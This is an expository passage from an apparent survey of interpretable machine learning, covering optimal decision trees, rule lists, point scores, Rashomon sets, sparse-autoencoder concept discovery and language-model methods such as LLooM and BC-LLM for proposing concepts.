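Any rule list is a tree that branches on one side only, so the same approach should work for trees in general, but there are far more trees than lists of the same depth. Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved in 1976 that constructing optimal binary trees is NP-complete (cited in *RS-ORT*, a 2025 paper on trees that predict numbers), so no known method finds an optimal tree quickly on every dataset.

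*Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) outlines how researchers have approached the problem since. Some used general-purpose optimisation programs. More recent methods combine branch and bound with dynamic programming, which solves each smaller problem once and reuses the answer. The applicants who have a steady job and have not missed a payment are the same group whichever question comes first, so the program needs to find the best subtree for them only once. These methods usually minimise the error rate plus λ for each leaf (an end point of the tree). In the loan table, the perfect tree has four leaves and the one-question tree has two, so the larger tree has the lower total when λ is below 0.0625, the same threshold as before.

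Exact search is still slow for deep trees. In *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025), Babbar, McTavish and colleagues search thoroughly near the top of the tree and greedily near the leaves, where a poor choice affects fewer cases. Their program ran orders of magnitude faster than fully optimal methods and lost almost no accuracy.

Leo Breiman, the statistician who helped create CART in 1984, gave trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that Breiman was grading CART, which doesn't optimise the whole tree. A poor result from CART therefore doesn't rule out a small, accurate tree.

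### Decision sets, additive models and point scores

In a rule list, "if S, repaid" applies only to people whom no earlier rule has covered. The rules in a decision set have no order, so each can be read on its own. In the simplest kind of set, all the rules predict the same outcome, and a person gets that prediction if any rule applies. RIPPER's two rules for default work this way, so a reader has to check both before predicting repayment. If a set has rules for both outcomes, it also needs a way to choose between them when they conflict.

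An additive model adds up a separate contribution from each attribute. In the simplest version, each extra year of age changes the total by the same amount. Rudin thinks this is almost never right in medicine or criminal justice. The risk of reoffending, for example, falls with age and then levels off. A generalised additive model lets each contribution follow a curve. The reader looks up the contribution for a person's age on one graph and for their number of earlier offences on another, then adds the two contributions.

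A point score is an additive model whose weights are small whole numbers. Doctors use one called CHADS₂ to estimate the risk of stroke in patients with an irregular heartbeat. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two for an earlier stroke or similar event. The doctor adds the points and looks up the risk for that total.

The lender could use a score that adds 2 points for a missed payment and 1 for high debt, subtracts 1 for a steady job, and predicts default at a total of 1 or more. This score makes exactly the same predictions as the first two trees, the three-rule list and RIPPER's two rules, so these forms differ only in what the reader has to do to follow them.

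| Form | The lender's model | What the reader does |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | M? Yes: default. No: S? Yes: repaid. No: D? Yes: default. No: repaid. | Follows one path |
| Rule list | If M, default; else if S, repaid; else if D, default; else repaid. | Reads down to the first rule that applies |
| Decision set | Default if M. Default if D and not S. Otherwise repaid. | Looks for any rule that applies |
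| Point score | M 2, D 1, S −1. Default at 1 or more. | Adds and compares |

Point scores are quick to use, but they can fit the data poorly in ways the total doesn't show. Letham and colleagues point out that in the study used to calibrate a later version of the stroke score, which has three more risk factors, patients with 8 points had a lower estimated risk (6.7%) than those with 7 (9.6%). People usually chose the factors and points for such scores by hand or by rounding the numbers in a larger model. Rudin argues that scores optimised directly from data can match much more complicated models in many applications.

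### Many good models

At λ = 0.05, three lists for the loan table tie for the lowest objective value, 0.15. Allowing values up to 0.03 higher adds the one-rule list.

| List | Cost | Homeowner with a large mortgage |
|---|---|---|
| If M, default; else if S, repaid; else if D, default; else repaid | 0.15 | default |
| If M, default; else if S, repaid; else if H, repaid; else default | 0.15 | repaid |
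| If M, default; else if H, repaid; else if S, repaid; else default | 0.15 | repaid |
| If M, default; else repaid | 0.175 | repaid |

CORELS would return only one of these. It proves that no list is better, but there may be an equally good list that treats some applicants differently.

Researchers call such a collection a Rashomon set, a name Breiman took from the Japanese film. It contains every model of a given kind whose objective value is within ε of the lowest possible, and here ε is 0.03. Listing the whole set is impossible for most kinds of model, but programs can now do it for small trees. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) extends the CORELS search to find all the near-optimal rule lists.

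Many members of the set are the same model in different words, like the second and third lists above. McTavish and colleagues counted the trees for the Broward County data that used at most three questions in a row and scored within 0.01 of the best. They found an average of 12,785. When they kept only one tree from each group that makes the same prediction for every possible person, 641 remained. About 95% of the trees were therefore rewordings of others, but any two of the remaining trees make different predictions for at least one possible person.

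Rudin, who helped develop Bayesian rule lists, falling rule lists and CORELS, sees this abundance as good news. People with identical records can have different outcomes, and she argues that this noise makes it harder to tell from a limited sample which models are really better. Complicated models then tend to do worse on new cases, and many models end up about equally good. Simple functions can often approximate complicated ones closely, so a large enough region of good complicated models is likely to contain a simple one. If so, a lender can use a model that fits on an index card without giving up accuracy.

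The argument requires enough noise and a class of simple models flexible enough to approximate the complicated ones. Rudin says it does not apply in the same way when the input settles the answer, such as whether a photograph contains a chair. She puts image and language problems, where neural networks dominate, in this category. The optimal methods matter because the argument shows only that a simple model is likely to exist, not how to find it.

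Her experience with New York's electricity grid supports the practical side. Her team tried to predict fires and explosions in manholes, using repair tickets and cable records that went back to the 1880s. In an interview, Scallan's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (August 2026), she calls her first attempt with a black-box model "a disaster". Once she switched to simple models, the power engineers could see what was wrong with the models and the data, and accuracy improved. This is one project, described by the person who ran it, but it suggests that people who know the subject can correct a model they can read, a benefit that wouldn't appear in an accuracy table.

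Breiman, however, saw a problem in the same abundance of models. He imagined two statisticians who each fit a model to the same data and find that it passes every test, "yet the two models give different pictures of nature's mechanism". Someone who reads the first of the four lists would conclude that debt matters once you know about missed payments and jobs, while someone who reads the second would conclude the same about home ownership. Both would have understood their list correctly without learning which of the two attributes matters.

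Rudin accepts that an attribute can be important in one good model and unimportant in another, so she proposes examining the whole set of good models to find which attributes matter in all, some or none of them. M appears in all four of the lender's lists, S in three, H in two and D in one. Home ownership (H) seems to matter more than debt (D) only because two of the lists are rewordings of each other. With one of them removed, H and D appear once each. McTavish and colleagues want to remove duplicates partly for this reason.

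Looking at the whole set helps someone who wants to learn about lending in general, but an individual applicant still gets a decision from whichever model the lender picked. The homeowner with the large mortgage can be refused a loan under one list and accepted under another that fits past data equally well. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) adds that changes in the training data or learning procedure can also make predictions arbitrary, and that a model drawn at random from the set may discriminate much more than the least discriminatory one. Rudin sees the range of models as an opportunity, since a lender can search it for one that meets a standard of fairness. That makes the choice less arbitrary only if someone states the standard and checks the alternatives.

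Even an attribute that appears in every good model, as missed payments do here, may only be a proxy for one the lender never recorded, such as income.

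## Finding concepts in a neural network's representations

An applicant's income may be missing from a lender's table but appear in a letter submitted with the application. Letters and photographs have no columns to search until someone decides what to record from them. A neural network can turn each letter or photograph into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, without anyone deciding what to record. A program can then look for concepts in those numbers.

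Individual numbers in an embedding are poor candidates for concepts because each may respond to several of them, as neuron 221 in BERT did. A popular remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second, much smaller network that rewrites each embedding as a few active features from a large set. Each feature still needs a description before it counts as a concept.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder has an encoder, which turns the embedding into features, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the embedding from them. In a common version:

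z = ReLU(TopK(W(e − a) + b))

ê = Vz + c

loss = ‖e − ê‖²

Here e is the embedding, z is the list of features and ê is the rebuilt embedding. The network learns the weights in W and V and the constants in a, b and c. TopK keeps the k largest features and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative ones to zero. Training reduces the loss, which is the sum of the squared differences between the numbers in e and ê. An older version has no fixed k and instead adds to the loss a penalty of λ times the sum of the features' sizes.

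Without the limit on active features, a network with enough features could copy each embedding number by number. It would reconstruct the embeddings perfectly, but its features wouldn't reveal any concepts.

Suppose each restaurant review has an embedding of two numbers. Complaints about service are at (3, 0), complaints about price at (0, 3) and complaints about hygiene at (2, 2). The first number is high for service and fairly high for hygiene, so it doesn't stand for one kind of complaint. Suppose also that the autoencoder has three features, only one of which can be active at a time. If it copied the two numbers, it would rebuild a hygiene complaint as (2, 0) or (0, 2), with a loss of 4. Using the third feature for the direction of (2, 2) lets it rebuild all three kinds of review exactly. If two features could be active at once, the autoencoder could rebuild (2, 2) by combining the service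 and price features, and would not need a hygiene feature.

The hope is that real text works like this. A large collection covers thousands of subjects, but any one sentence touches only a few. Carlson connects the idea to the hypotheses that language models represent concepts as directions in the embedding and that they use more of these directions than the embedding has numbers. If both are true, a large set of rarely active features should be able to separate the concepts. But nothing in the loss refers to meaning, so if the reviews at (2, 2) had been complaints about both service and price, the autoencoder would have given that combination its own feature.

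The user chooses the number of features, M, and the number that can be active for each input, k. An autoencoder trained on restaurant reviews might have one feature for any mention of price if it has 16 features in total, but separate features for high and low prices if it has 32. Allowing more active features per review lets the autoencoder also represent minor details, such as the number of exclamation marks. Larger values of M and k give narrower concepts, but also more features that are redundant or that nobody can interpret.

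### From headlines to a hypothesis

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) introduces HypotheSAEs, a method that uses these features to find what predicts an outcome. One of its datasets came from Upworthy, a website that tested headlines by randomly showing readers different ones for the same article. The researchers paired each article's headlines with the highest and lowest click rates, then looked for concepts that predict which of the two had the higher rate.

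1. Train the autoencoder. A ready-made model from OpenAI turned each headline into 1,536 numbers. Two autoencoders, with 256 and 32 features, learned to rebuild these without any information about clicks.
2. Select features. For each pair, the program subtracted one headline's features from the other's and fitted a regression that predicted the winner from the differences. The regression used a lasso penalty, which sets most weights to exactly zero. Movva and colleagues adjusted the penalty until 20 features were left.
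3. Describe them. For each selected feature, the language model GPT-4o read ten headlines in which it was strongly active and ten in which it was weakly active, and proposed a concept that separated them. It did this three times. A cheaper model applied each description to 200 headlines, and the program kept the description that best matched the feature.

Movva and colleagues illustrate the last step with one of the selected features. Its value was high for a headline about rescuers who went to help a hurt dog and found "a big surprise", and for another about a little girl who "stunned" people around the world. It was low for headlines about an inspiring bike ride and a cable package. GPT-4o described the feature as "mentions being surprised or shocked".

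The cheaper model then labelled 4,400 held-out pairs using only the descriptions. Headlines that mentioned surprise won about 16 percentage points more often, and the effect remained significant in a regression that included the other 19 hypotheses, even with a stricter threshold to correct for testing so many. Readers saw the headlines at random, so a difference in clicks between two headlines must come from their wording. But the mention of surprise may not be the cause, because headlines that mention it may also differ from their rivals in other ways.

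As in Carlson's method, selection comes before description, so a bad description can waste a good feature. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without something, for an outcome between 0 and 1. Then S for the description differs from S for the feature by at most

δ = (1 − min(recall, precision)) / min(P(no concept), P(feature inactive))

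If the members are the texts that activate the feature, recall is the description's coverage and precision is its purity. If the feature and the described concept each occur in 10% of texts, and recall and precision are both 0.8, δ is 0.2/0.9 = 0.22. All but one of the significant effects in the headlines were smaller than 0.22. The proof explains why accurate descriptions help, but it could not have guaranteed findings of this size without the held-out test.

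The choice of description makes a large difference. For one feature of restaurant reviews, the best of ten descriptions, about disputes over billing or refunds, explained 10% of the variation in star ratings. The worst, about the restaurant's attempts to respond to a complaint, explained 0.3%.

### How much HypotheSAEs finds

Movva and colleagues tested the method on Wikipedia articles and congressional bills that people had already sorted into narrow topics, so the right answers were known. They marked every text in the five most common topics as positive, or the fifteen most common in a harder version, and hid the topics from the method. It then had to work out which subjects the positive texts were about. They scored each hypothesis by F1, which is 1 if the hypothesis picks out exactly the texts in a topic and falls if it misses some or includes others.

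They also looked for 20 hypotheses in each of three real datasets: the headlines, Yelp restaurant reviews with their star ratings, and speeches from the 2005–07 US Congress with the speaker's party. They compared their method with three others. BERTopic groups similar embeddings and has a language model name the groups. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome, has a language model describe its neurons, and refines the descriptions over several rounds. HypoGeniC asks a language model to propose hypotheses from labelled examples.

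| | HypotheSAEs | BERTopic | NLParam | HypoGeniC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, 5 Wikipedia topics | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| F1, 15 Wikipedia topics | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| F1, 5 bill topics | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Significant hypotheses, of 60 | 45 | 23 | 24 | 20 |
| Time on the speeches | 18 minutes | 3 minutes | 15 hours | 10 hours |
| Cost on the speeches | $1.29 | $0.19 | $69.92 | $11.02 |

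HypotheSAEs outscored BERTopic on the hidden topics by an average of 0.06, with most of the gain coming from Wikipedia. Among the five Wikipedia topics, it identified episodes of *The Simpsons* almost perfectly but described roads in the north-eastern United States as New York state routes. HypotheSAEs uses a language model less than NLParam and HypoGeniC do, because the model reads examples only for the selected features, while the other two methods have it check candidate hypotheses against every training text. Those two methods ran on at most 20,000 speech excerpts, compared with 114,000 for HypotheSAEs.

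Many of the significant hypotheses overlap, so their count overstates the number of distinct findings. Six of the fifteen for Yelp are versions of bad service or rude staff. However, the hypotheses tend to be more specific than those of HypoGeniC. HypoGeniC predicted ratings slightly better, but it used hypotheses such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which is close to restating the rating.

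The speeches are a better test of whether the method adds anything, because economists had already listed 300 phrases that mark Republican or Democratic speakers. Movva and colleagues measured prediction by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen Republican speech as more Republican than a randomly chosen Democratic one. Guessing gives 0.5. Counts of the 300 phrases gave 0.61, and adding 33 significant hypotheses from a longer run raised this to 0.74. The hypotheses were also easier to understand. Democrats used the phrase "oil companies" more often, but readers can't tell from the phrase alone whether a speaker approved of them. The corresponding hypothesis was that the speech criticises oil companies.

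### Comparing like with like

The strongest sign of a Republican speaker in the main run was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent". Republicans controlled Congress at the time, so the phrase probably reflects who was running its business. It is little help in learning how the parties differ on policy.

*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) lets the researcher name a covariate, such as whether a speech is about policy or procedure, and search for differences that hold within each group. The method changes only the selection step. One version subtracts the group's average from each feature and from the outcome, so the remaining values show how each speech differs from others in its group. It then gives more weight to speeches from the rarer group so that the larger one doesn't dominate.

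Subtracting averages fails when a difference between the collections reverses as the covariate changes. For example, if bills about mental health are typical of collection A before 2011 and of collection B afterwards, the topic may have no overall association with either collection. A second version therefore adds a copy of each feature multiplied by the covariate, so that the same feature can have different weights in the two periods.

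Xu and colleagues tested both versions on bills with hidden differences. When the topics of interest were rare, the version that subtracts averages and reweights reached an F1 of 0.53, compared with 0.23 for the ordinary lasso. The version with multiplied features did no better than the ordinary lasso, partly because it has to estimate many more weights from few examples. When differences changed direction, the version with multiplied features reached 0.58, compared with 0.36 for the lasso, and subtracting averages brought no significant gain. Researchers therefore need some idea of which problem they have before choosing a method.

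For the real data, two political scholars rated hypotheses about the speeches, and two education researchers rated hypotheses about how well mathematics teachers deal with pupils' errors. In the classroom transcripts, the ordinary search found that teachers used "management language to enforce compliance". The new search, which took account of classroom management, found that teachers had pupils explain concepts to one another in small groups. Hypotheses found only by the new search averaged 3.10 for helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 2.50 for those found only by the ordinary search. With just five hypotheses on each side, this evidence is encouraging but thin. The method also can't identify a covariate the researcher hasn't thought of.

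### Comparing what language models write

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing autoencoder, with about 61,500 described features, instead of training a new one for each dataset. The autoencoder works on the internal numbers of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, as Llama processes a document piece by piece. The document's score on each feature is the highest value the feature reaches anywhere in it. Llama only has to process the text, so the same features can describe answers written by any other model.

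To compare models, the program counts how many of each model's answers activate each feature and looks for the largest differences. A language model writes new descriptions of the relevant features and summarises them in up to ten hypotheses. Another language model then checks every answer for the proposed property. Jiang and colleagues compared xAI's Grok-4 with nine other leading models on 1,000 prompts and found that it clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often. One riddle described eggs in a carton but ended by asking how many had left "the basket". Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle had not mentioned a basket earlier and answered several readings of the question.

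Doing the whole comparison with language models cost two to eight times as much and found smaller differences on average. The features can also show which properties occur together. Jiang and colleagues hid ten artificial texts among 990 ordinary ones, including Croatian texts full of emojis and discussions of baseball rules in slang. They found the hidden combinations by ranking pairs of features that often appeared together but had unrelated descriptions. A language model that read all the texts found them only in some runs, depending on the order of the texts. In data used to train the model Tulu 3, the same kind of search found a math prompt format that led the model to write "I hope it is correct".

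### Splitting a concept into narrower ones

The features so far form a flat list, without the broader and narrower concepts of Wille's lattices or COBWEB. *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders to find a lower level of concepts. It starts with a concept embedding model, a relative of the concept bottleneck model. A concept bottleneck model scores concepts that someone has named, such as "contains vegetables", and then predicts the answer from those scores alone. A concept embedding model passes on more information. It learns two embeddings for each concept, one for when the concept is present and one for when it is absent, and mixes them according to the concept's probability.

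A kitchen photograph with onions and one with carrots may both contain vegetables, but the model can still give "contains vegetables" a different embedding in each. Concept Splitting looks for such differences:

1. Collect the embeddings of "contains vegetables" for all training images, and separate the images where the model predicts vegetables from those where it doesn't.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on each set.
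3. Treat each feature as a sub-concept and label the images that activate it. A person can look at the images with the highest values and decide what it stands for.
4. Train a new model on the original concepts and the new labels.

A sub-concept found among the images with vegetables can apply only to images in which the first model detected vegetables. The narrower concept therefore always lies inside the broader one, as in a lattice, but errors about the broader concept carry over to the narrower one. If the first model fails to detect the vegetables in a photograph, the photograph is also labeled "no onions", even if it shows onions.

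Hill and colleagues checked the sub-concepts against labels they had withheld, such as the ingredients in computer-generated kitchens. They paired each withheld label with the sub-concept that matched it best, provided the AUC was above 0.7. The new model's average AUC for these labels ranged from 0.85 to 0.93 across five datasets. A control model with the same structure but no sub-concept labels reached 0.73 to 0.88 after the same matching, so some of the score comes from choosing the best match among many candidates. The averages also leave out every sub-concept that matched no label, so they don't measure how many of the discovered sub-concepts were meaningless.

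ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has no suitable withheld labels, so people checked the sub-concepts instead. A vision-language model named each sub-concept, and 20 participants judged whether images that were supposed to show it fitted the name. They agreed that the image fitted in 55% of answers, compared with 1% for random images.

A person can correct these models while they are in use. If the person says there are no onions, the model sets the probability of onions to zero. If the person says there are onions, the model sets it to one, marks vegetables as present and sets the other vegetable sub-concepts to zero. The last step seems risky, since a kitchen can contain both onions and carrots, and confirming the onions would set carrots to zero. In the tests, the corrections came from the withheld labels. Correcting sub-concepts usually made the final predictions more accurate,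 although some corrections had no effect and a few made them slightly worse. Hill and colleagues have not yet tested whether people find corrections at this level of detail manageable.

*Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026), a second paper by the same team, adds another level of concepts. Each feature of the autoencoder has a smaller autoencoder beneath it, which contributes only when that feature is active. One feature might stand for apples and one below it for red apples. On a new set of artificial kitchens, the average AUC was 0.80 for ingredients and 0.79 for their varieties. Only this dataset had withheld labels for the lowest level, and its makers had designed it to contain such a hierarchy. Again, most corrections improved the final predictions or left them unchanged, but some made them worse.

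### Known and unknown concepts

While these methods were appearing, other results made researchers doubt that sparse autoencoders were useful. Peng and colleagues review two large studies from 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 yes/no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They trained one set of classifiers on a language model's internal numbers and another on sparse autoencoder features computed from those numbers. The features gave no advantage, even when examples were scarce or some labels were wrong. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that four simpler methods, including asking a language model directly, detected them better than sparse autoencoders did. Prompting and further training also worked better than adjusting a feature for making a model mention a given concept. After these results, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind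 said it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

Detection losses occur because the encoder computes the features from the embedding. The features therefore can't contain information that the embedding lacks, and the limit on active features usually discards some of what the embedding has. In Movva and colleagues' headline data, replacing the embeddings with all the autoencoder's features lowered the AUC by 0.08, more than any later step did. On the reviews and speeches, the same step reduced performance only slightly.

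Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that they concern a different task from discovery, one where the researcher already has a concept and wants to detect it or act on it. A researcher who wants to know why some headlines get more clicks has no concept to give a classifier and needs a list of candidates. Peng and colleagues' main evidence is HypotheSAEs, along with work by Lindsey and colleagues that used similar features to see which concepts a language model represents partway through a task, such as after it writes the first line of a poem.

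The distinction is sound, though Peng and Movva helped create HypotheSAEs and so are partly defending their own method. Results from other groups offer some support. Xu and colleagues compared an ordinary lasso on sparse autoencoder features with a language model that was given a sample of the texts and the covariates. When the topics of interest were common, the two methods had similar F1 scores, 0.39 for the lasso and 0.41 for the language model. When the topics were rare, the lasso scored 0.23 and the language model 0.08. The hidden combinations that Jiang and colleagues recovered were also rare. One would expect sparse autoencoders to have an advantage in such cases, because the autoencoder processes every text, while a language model has to pick out a few unusual ones in a sample or a very long prompt.

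The evidence that sparse autoencoders are the best way to list unknown concepts is weaker. BERTopic lists them too, and on the bills it came within 0.02 of HypotheSAEs in F1. BERTopic is no longer cheaper if HypotheSAEs skips the comparison of candidate descriptions, which lowers the cost for the speeches to $0.15 with almost the same results. The difference was clearest on the headlines, where HypotheSAEs found 15 significant hypotheses and BERTopic found one. BERTopic puts each headline in a single group, usually by subject, whereas a sparse autoencoder can have several features active for the same headline, and one of them can capture surprise in headlines on any subject.

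Researchers can also combine the two jobs, using a search to find a concept, such as "mentions being surprised or shocked", and then whichever method detects it best. In the final test in HypotheSAEs, a language model decides which headlines mention surprise, without using the autoencoder.

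## Asking language models to propose concepts

A language model can also propose the concepts itself. It reads samples from two groups of texts and describes ways the groups might differ. A second step then counts how often each description is true of additional samples. This method needs no table of attributes, and its concepts are in words from the start.

### Propose, then count

In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, to propose descriptions of how two groups of texts differ. GPT-3 could read only a few pages at once, so each prompt contained five texts from each group. Repeating this with different texts gave 60 candidate descriptions, such as "is more positive". Another language model then judged which text each candidate fitted better in 400 random pairs, each with one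 text from each group. The program kept the five candidates that separated the groups most reliably.

Zhong and colleagues tried this on 54 tasks in which people had already described what set one group apart. A smaller version of GPT-3, with no checking, came close to a human description in 4 tasks (7%). Adding the check raised this to 17, then training the model on examples of good descriptions raised it to 33 (61%), and switching to the largest GPT-3 raised it to 41 (76%). The check helps so much because a model shown ten texts can easily describe a quirk of those ten that may not hold for the rest of the group.

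Some of the program's descriptions corrected researchers' beliefs about their data. Several teams had used a dataset called SUBJ to test whether models recognise subjective writing. The program described SUBJ as a contrast between film reviews and plot summaries, which is how its makers had built it.

A difference between two groups of texts can be real but useless to the user, so Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, let the user state a goal, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs. They judged each description on validity and relevance. Validity is the share of texts in group A that the description fits minus the share in group B. If 30% of patients on drug A and 10% of those on drug B mention paranoia, the validity is 0.2. Relevance is a rating from 0 to 2. The description "achieves higher scores"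 perfectly separates good essays from poor ones, but it has no relevance for someone who wants to know how their styles differ.

The team collected 675 problems from business, politics, health and other fields, and split each collection of texts in half. The program searched one half, and human raters checked a sample of its findings on the other. Stating the goal made the program propose relevant candidates 31% more often.

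Recent versions often compare the outputs of two language models. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) replaces validity with two measures, both computed on held-out answers. Frequency is the share of answer pairs in which either model shows the described behaviour, and accuracy is the share of those pairs in which the predicted model shows it. For example, if the description is "model A asks for clarification", and in 100 pairs of answers only A does so in 18 and only B does so in 2, the frequency is 0.20, the accuracy is 0.90 and the validity is only 0.16. Validity alone would not show how reliable this uncommon difference is.

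*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) also hides from the judge which model wrote each text. Otherwise, the judge might report the behaviour in texts from the model that is supposed to show it. The paper corrects for the number of descriptions it tests as well. Standards still vary between papers. Jiang and colleagues, for example, counted a difference as valid if the property was more common in one set of answers by more than one percentage point. With 1,000 answers per model, that can be a difference of only 11 answers, which could easily be chance.

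### Concepts with inclusion criteria

Lam, Teoh and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Induction*, present LLooM, a program that looks for concepts in a single collection of texts. It works like a researcher coding interviews by hand:

1. Distil. A language model picks out quotations from each text and condenses them into a few short bullet points.
2. Cluster. The program pools the bullet points from all the texts and groups similar ones by their embeddings, so one text can contribute to several groups.
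3. Synthesise. GPT-4 looks for patterns within each group, which need not cover the whole group. For each pattern, it writes a name and an inclusion criterion, which is a question that decides whether a text belongs.
4. Score. A language model answers the question for every text, on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and gives a reason.
5. Loop. The program can start again with the texts that no concept covers, or that only very broad concepts cover.

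A run cost $1.44 and took 14 minutes on average, and scoring accounted for about four-fifths of the cost.

The topic model BERTopic returned keyword lists such as "women, power, female" for a set of social media posts about feminism. LLooM's concepts for the same posts included "Criticism of traditional gender roles", with the criterion "Does the example critique or challenge traditional gender roles or expectations?"

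Someone checking the keyword list can't tell whether a post praising a female politician belongs. They have to make up a rule, and someone else may make up a different one. With the criterion, they can decide whether any post belongs, compare their answer with the program's, and look for posts it missed. They can also find fault with the criterion. For example, the criterion for another LLooM concept, "Gender stereotypes", was whether a post reinforces or challenges traditional gender roles. A reader can see without reading any posts that this groups people with opposite views together.

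Unlike a rule in computer code, a criterion needs a person or language model to apply it. Lam and colleagues found that LLooM's scores agreed with people's judgements about as well as people agreed with each other. Kappa was about 0.64 in both cases, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. LLooM's precision was 0.70, so people rejected about three in ten of the texts it placed in a concept.

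Lam and colleagues tested whether LLooM finds the right concepts by running it on about 200 Wikipedia articles and 200 congressional bills that people had already sorted into topics. On the bills, it found 74% of the topics, compared with 56% for GPT-4 Turbo reading the documents directly and 29% for BERTopic. On Wikipedia, LLooM found 81% and GPT-4 Turbo 82%, possibly because GPT-4 Turbo had seen the articles and their labels in training. For a third test, GPT-4 wrote texts on 40 narrow political subjects, such as health insurance, that fell under ten broad ones. LLooM and GPT-4 Turbo both found nearly all the broad subjects, but LLooM found 71% of the narrow ones and GPT-4 Turbo 55%.

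These figures measure how many known topics a method finds and don't penalise it for adding useless ones. Among the posts about feminism, BERTopic found groups about patriarchy and unequal pay that LLooM missed, although LLooM had processed only a sample of the posts.

Lam and colleagues also gave LLooM to two researchers who had published work on the data it analysed. One, who had studied hostility between political parties on Facebook, rated 18 of LLooM's 20 concepts and 5 of BERTopic's 8 topics as helpful. The other, who had studied research on human-computer interaction, rated all 16 of LLooM's concepts and 8 of BERTopic's 12 topics as helpful.

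The first researcher noticed posts that dramatised the effects of policies and wrote a new criterion for whether a post mentions a crisis caused by a policy. Within seconds, LLooM found a group of very hostile posts. The researcher then tried "social distrust", an idea from political science, and found that those posts were moderately hostile but not among the worst. So writing criteria let the researcher test a hunch and get an unexpected answer. The same researcher worried that seeing LLooM's categories first might influence their own judgement, and the other wanted figures on the tool's reliability. The study had only two participants, in one-hour sessions, so it can't be used to estimate how often an analyst would notice a bad concept.

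### Searching for concepts that predict well together

LLooM's concepts summarise a collection, but a hospital that wants to know which patients are likely to be readmitted needs a few concepts that predict well together. In *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024) developed BC-LLM to find such concepts. It produces a concept bottleneck model, in which a language model answers a few questions about each patient, mostly yes-or-no, and a simple additive model turns the answers into a probability of readmission.

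Before the search, the language model notes key phrases in each patient's record and suggests a starting set of concepts. Each iteration then tries to replace one of them:

1. Drop a concept. The program removes one concept and takes a random half of the patients. Within that half, it finds the key phrases that best predict readmission on top of the remaining concepts.
2. Propose replacements. The language model reads those phrases and suggests several questions. Given "chronic kidney disease" and "acute kidney injury", it might suggest "Does the patient have a history of kidney disease?"
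3. Label the patients. The language model answers the new questions for every patient.
4. Accept or reject. The program picks one of the candidates, favouring those that predict well, and compares it with the dropped concept on the other half of the patients.

In the simplest version, with one candidate, the chance of accepting it is

α = min(1, P(held-back outcomes | new set) / P(held-back outcomes | old set))

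where both probabilities come from models that have learned from the first half. The program always accepts a better concept and sometimes accepts a worse one. Suppose the old set gives each of four held-back outcomes a probability of 0.7, and the new set gives each 0.6. The ratio is 0.6⁴/0.7⁴ = 0.54, so the new concept has a 54% chance of getting in. With 40 held-back outcomes, the chance falls to 0.2%.

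Because of this rule, the program visits sets of concepts roughly in proportion to their posterior probability (their probability given the data). The search for Bayesian rule lists visits lists of rules in the same way. The share of visited sets that contain a concept shows how strongly the data support it. In the hospital study, "history of drug use" was in 76% of the sets, "hypertension" in 47% and "substance dependence" in 6%. These shares are rough, since the search made only five passes through four concepts. The low share for substance dependence also doesn't mean that it is unimportant, because it adds little to a set that already includes drug use.

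A posterior also requires a prior, which is how plausible each concept was before anyone saw the data. Nobody can write a prior for every possible question about a patient, so the language model supplies it through the questions it proposes. Showing the model half the data helps it propose relevant questions and leaves the other half for testing them. Feng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the search settles on the best-predicting concepts as the data grow, even if the language model's prior is poor. But prediction here is based on the language model's answers about each patient, and the proof doesn't guarantee that those answers match the wording of the questions.

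Feng and colleagues tested BC-LLM on images, text and hospital records:

- Images. The task was to tell apart the species within each of 37 families of birds, without the language model knowing that the labels were species. BC-LLM was right 68.0% of the time, compared with 65.8% for a model that used human-labelled features and 66.4% for a neural network. The margins of error overlap heavily, so the safest conclusion is that readable concepts cost little or no accuracy here.
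- Text. The researchers took real patient notes and generated an artificial outcome from five facts, including smoking and unemployment. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted as well as a model that was given the five facts. It kept several versions of the smoking question because the data couldn't distinguish them.
- Hospital records. An existing model predicted readmission for heart failure patients from laboratory values and similar data, with an AUC of 0.60. Adding four concepts from doctors' notes raised this to 0.64. With 500 test patients, the margin of error runs from 0.58 to 0.70, so the improvement is uncertain.

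Four clinicians rated how relevant the hospital concepts were on a scale of 1 to 3. BC-LLM's concepts averaged 2.5, and the other methods' concepts averaged 2.1 or less. The clinicians liked that some concepts suggested an action, such as making sure follow-up appointments were scheduled. But a concept can predict readmission without causing it, and the ratings don't show whether the language model had labelled the patients correctly.

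### Scores that carry more than their names

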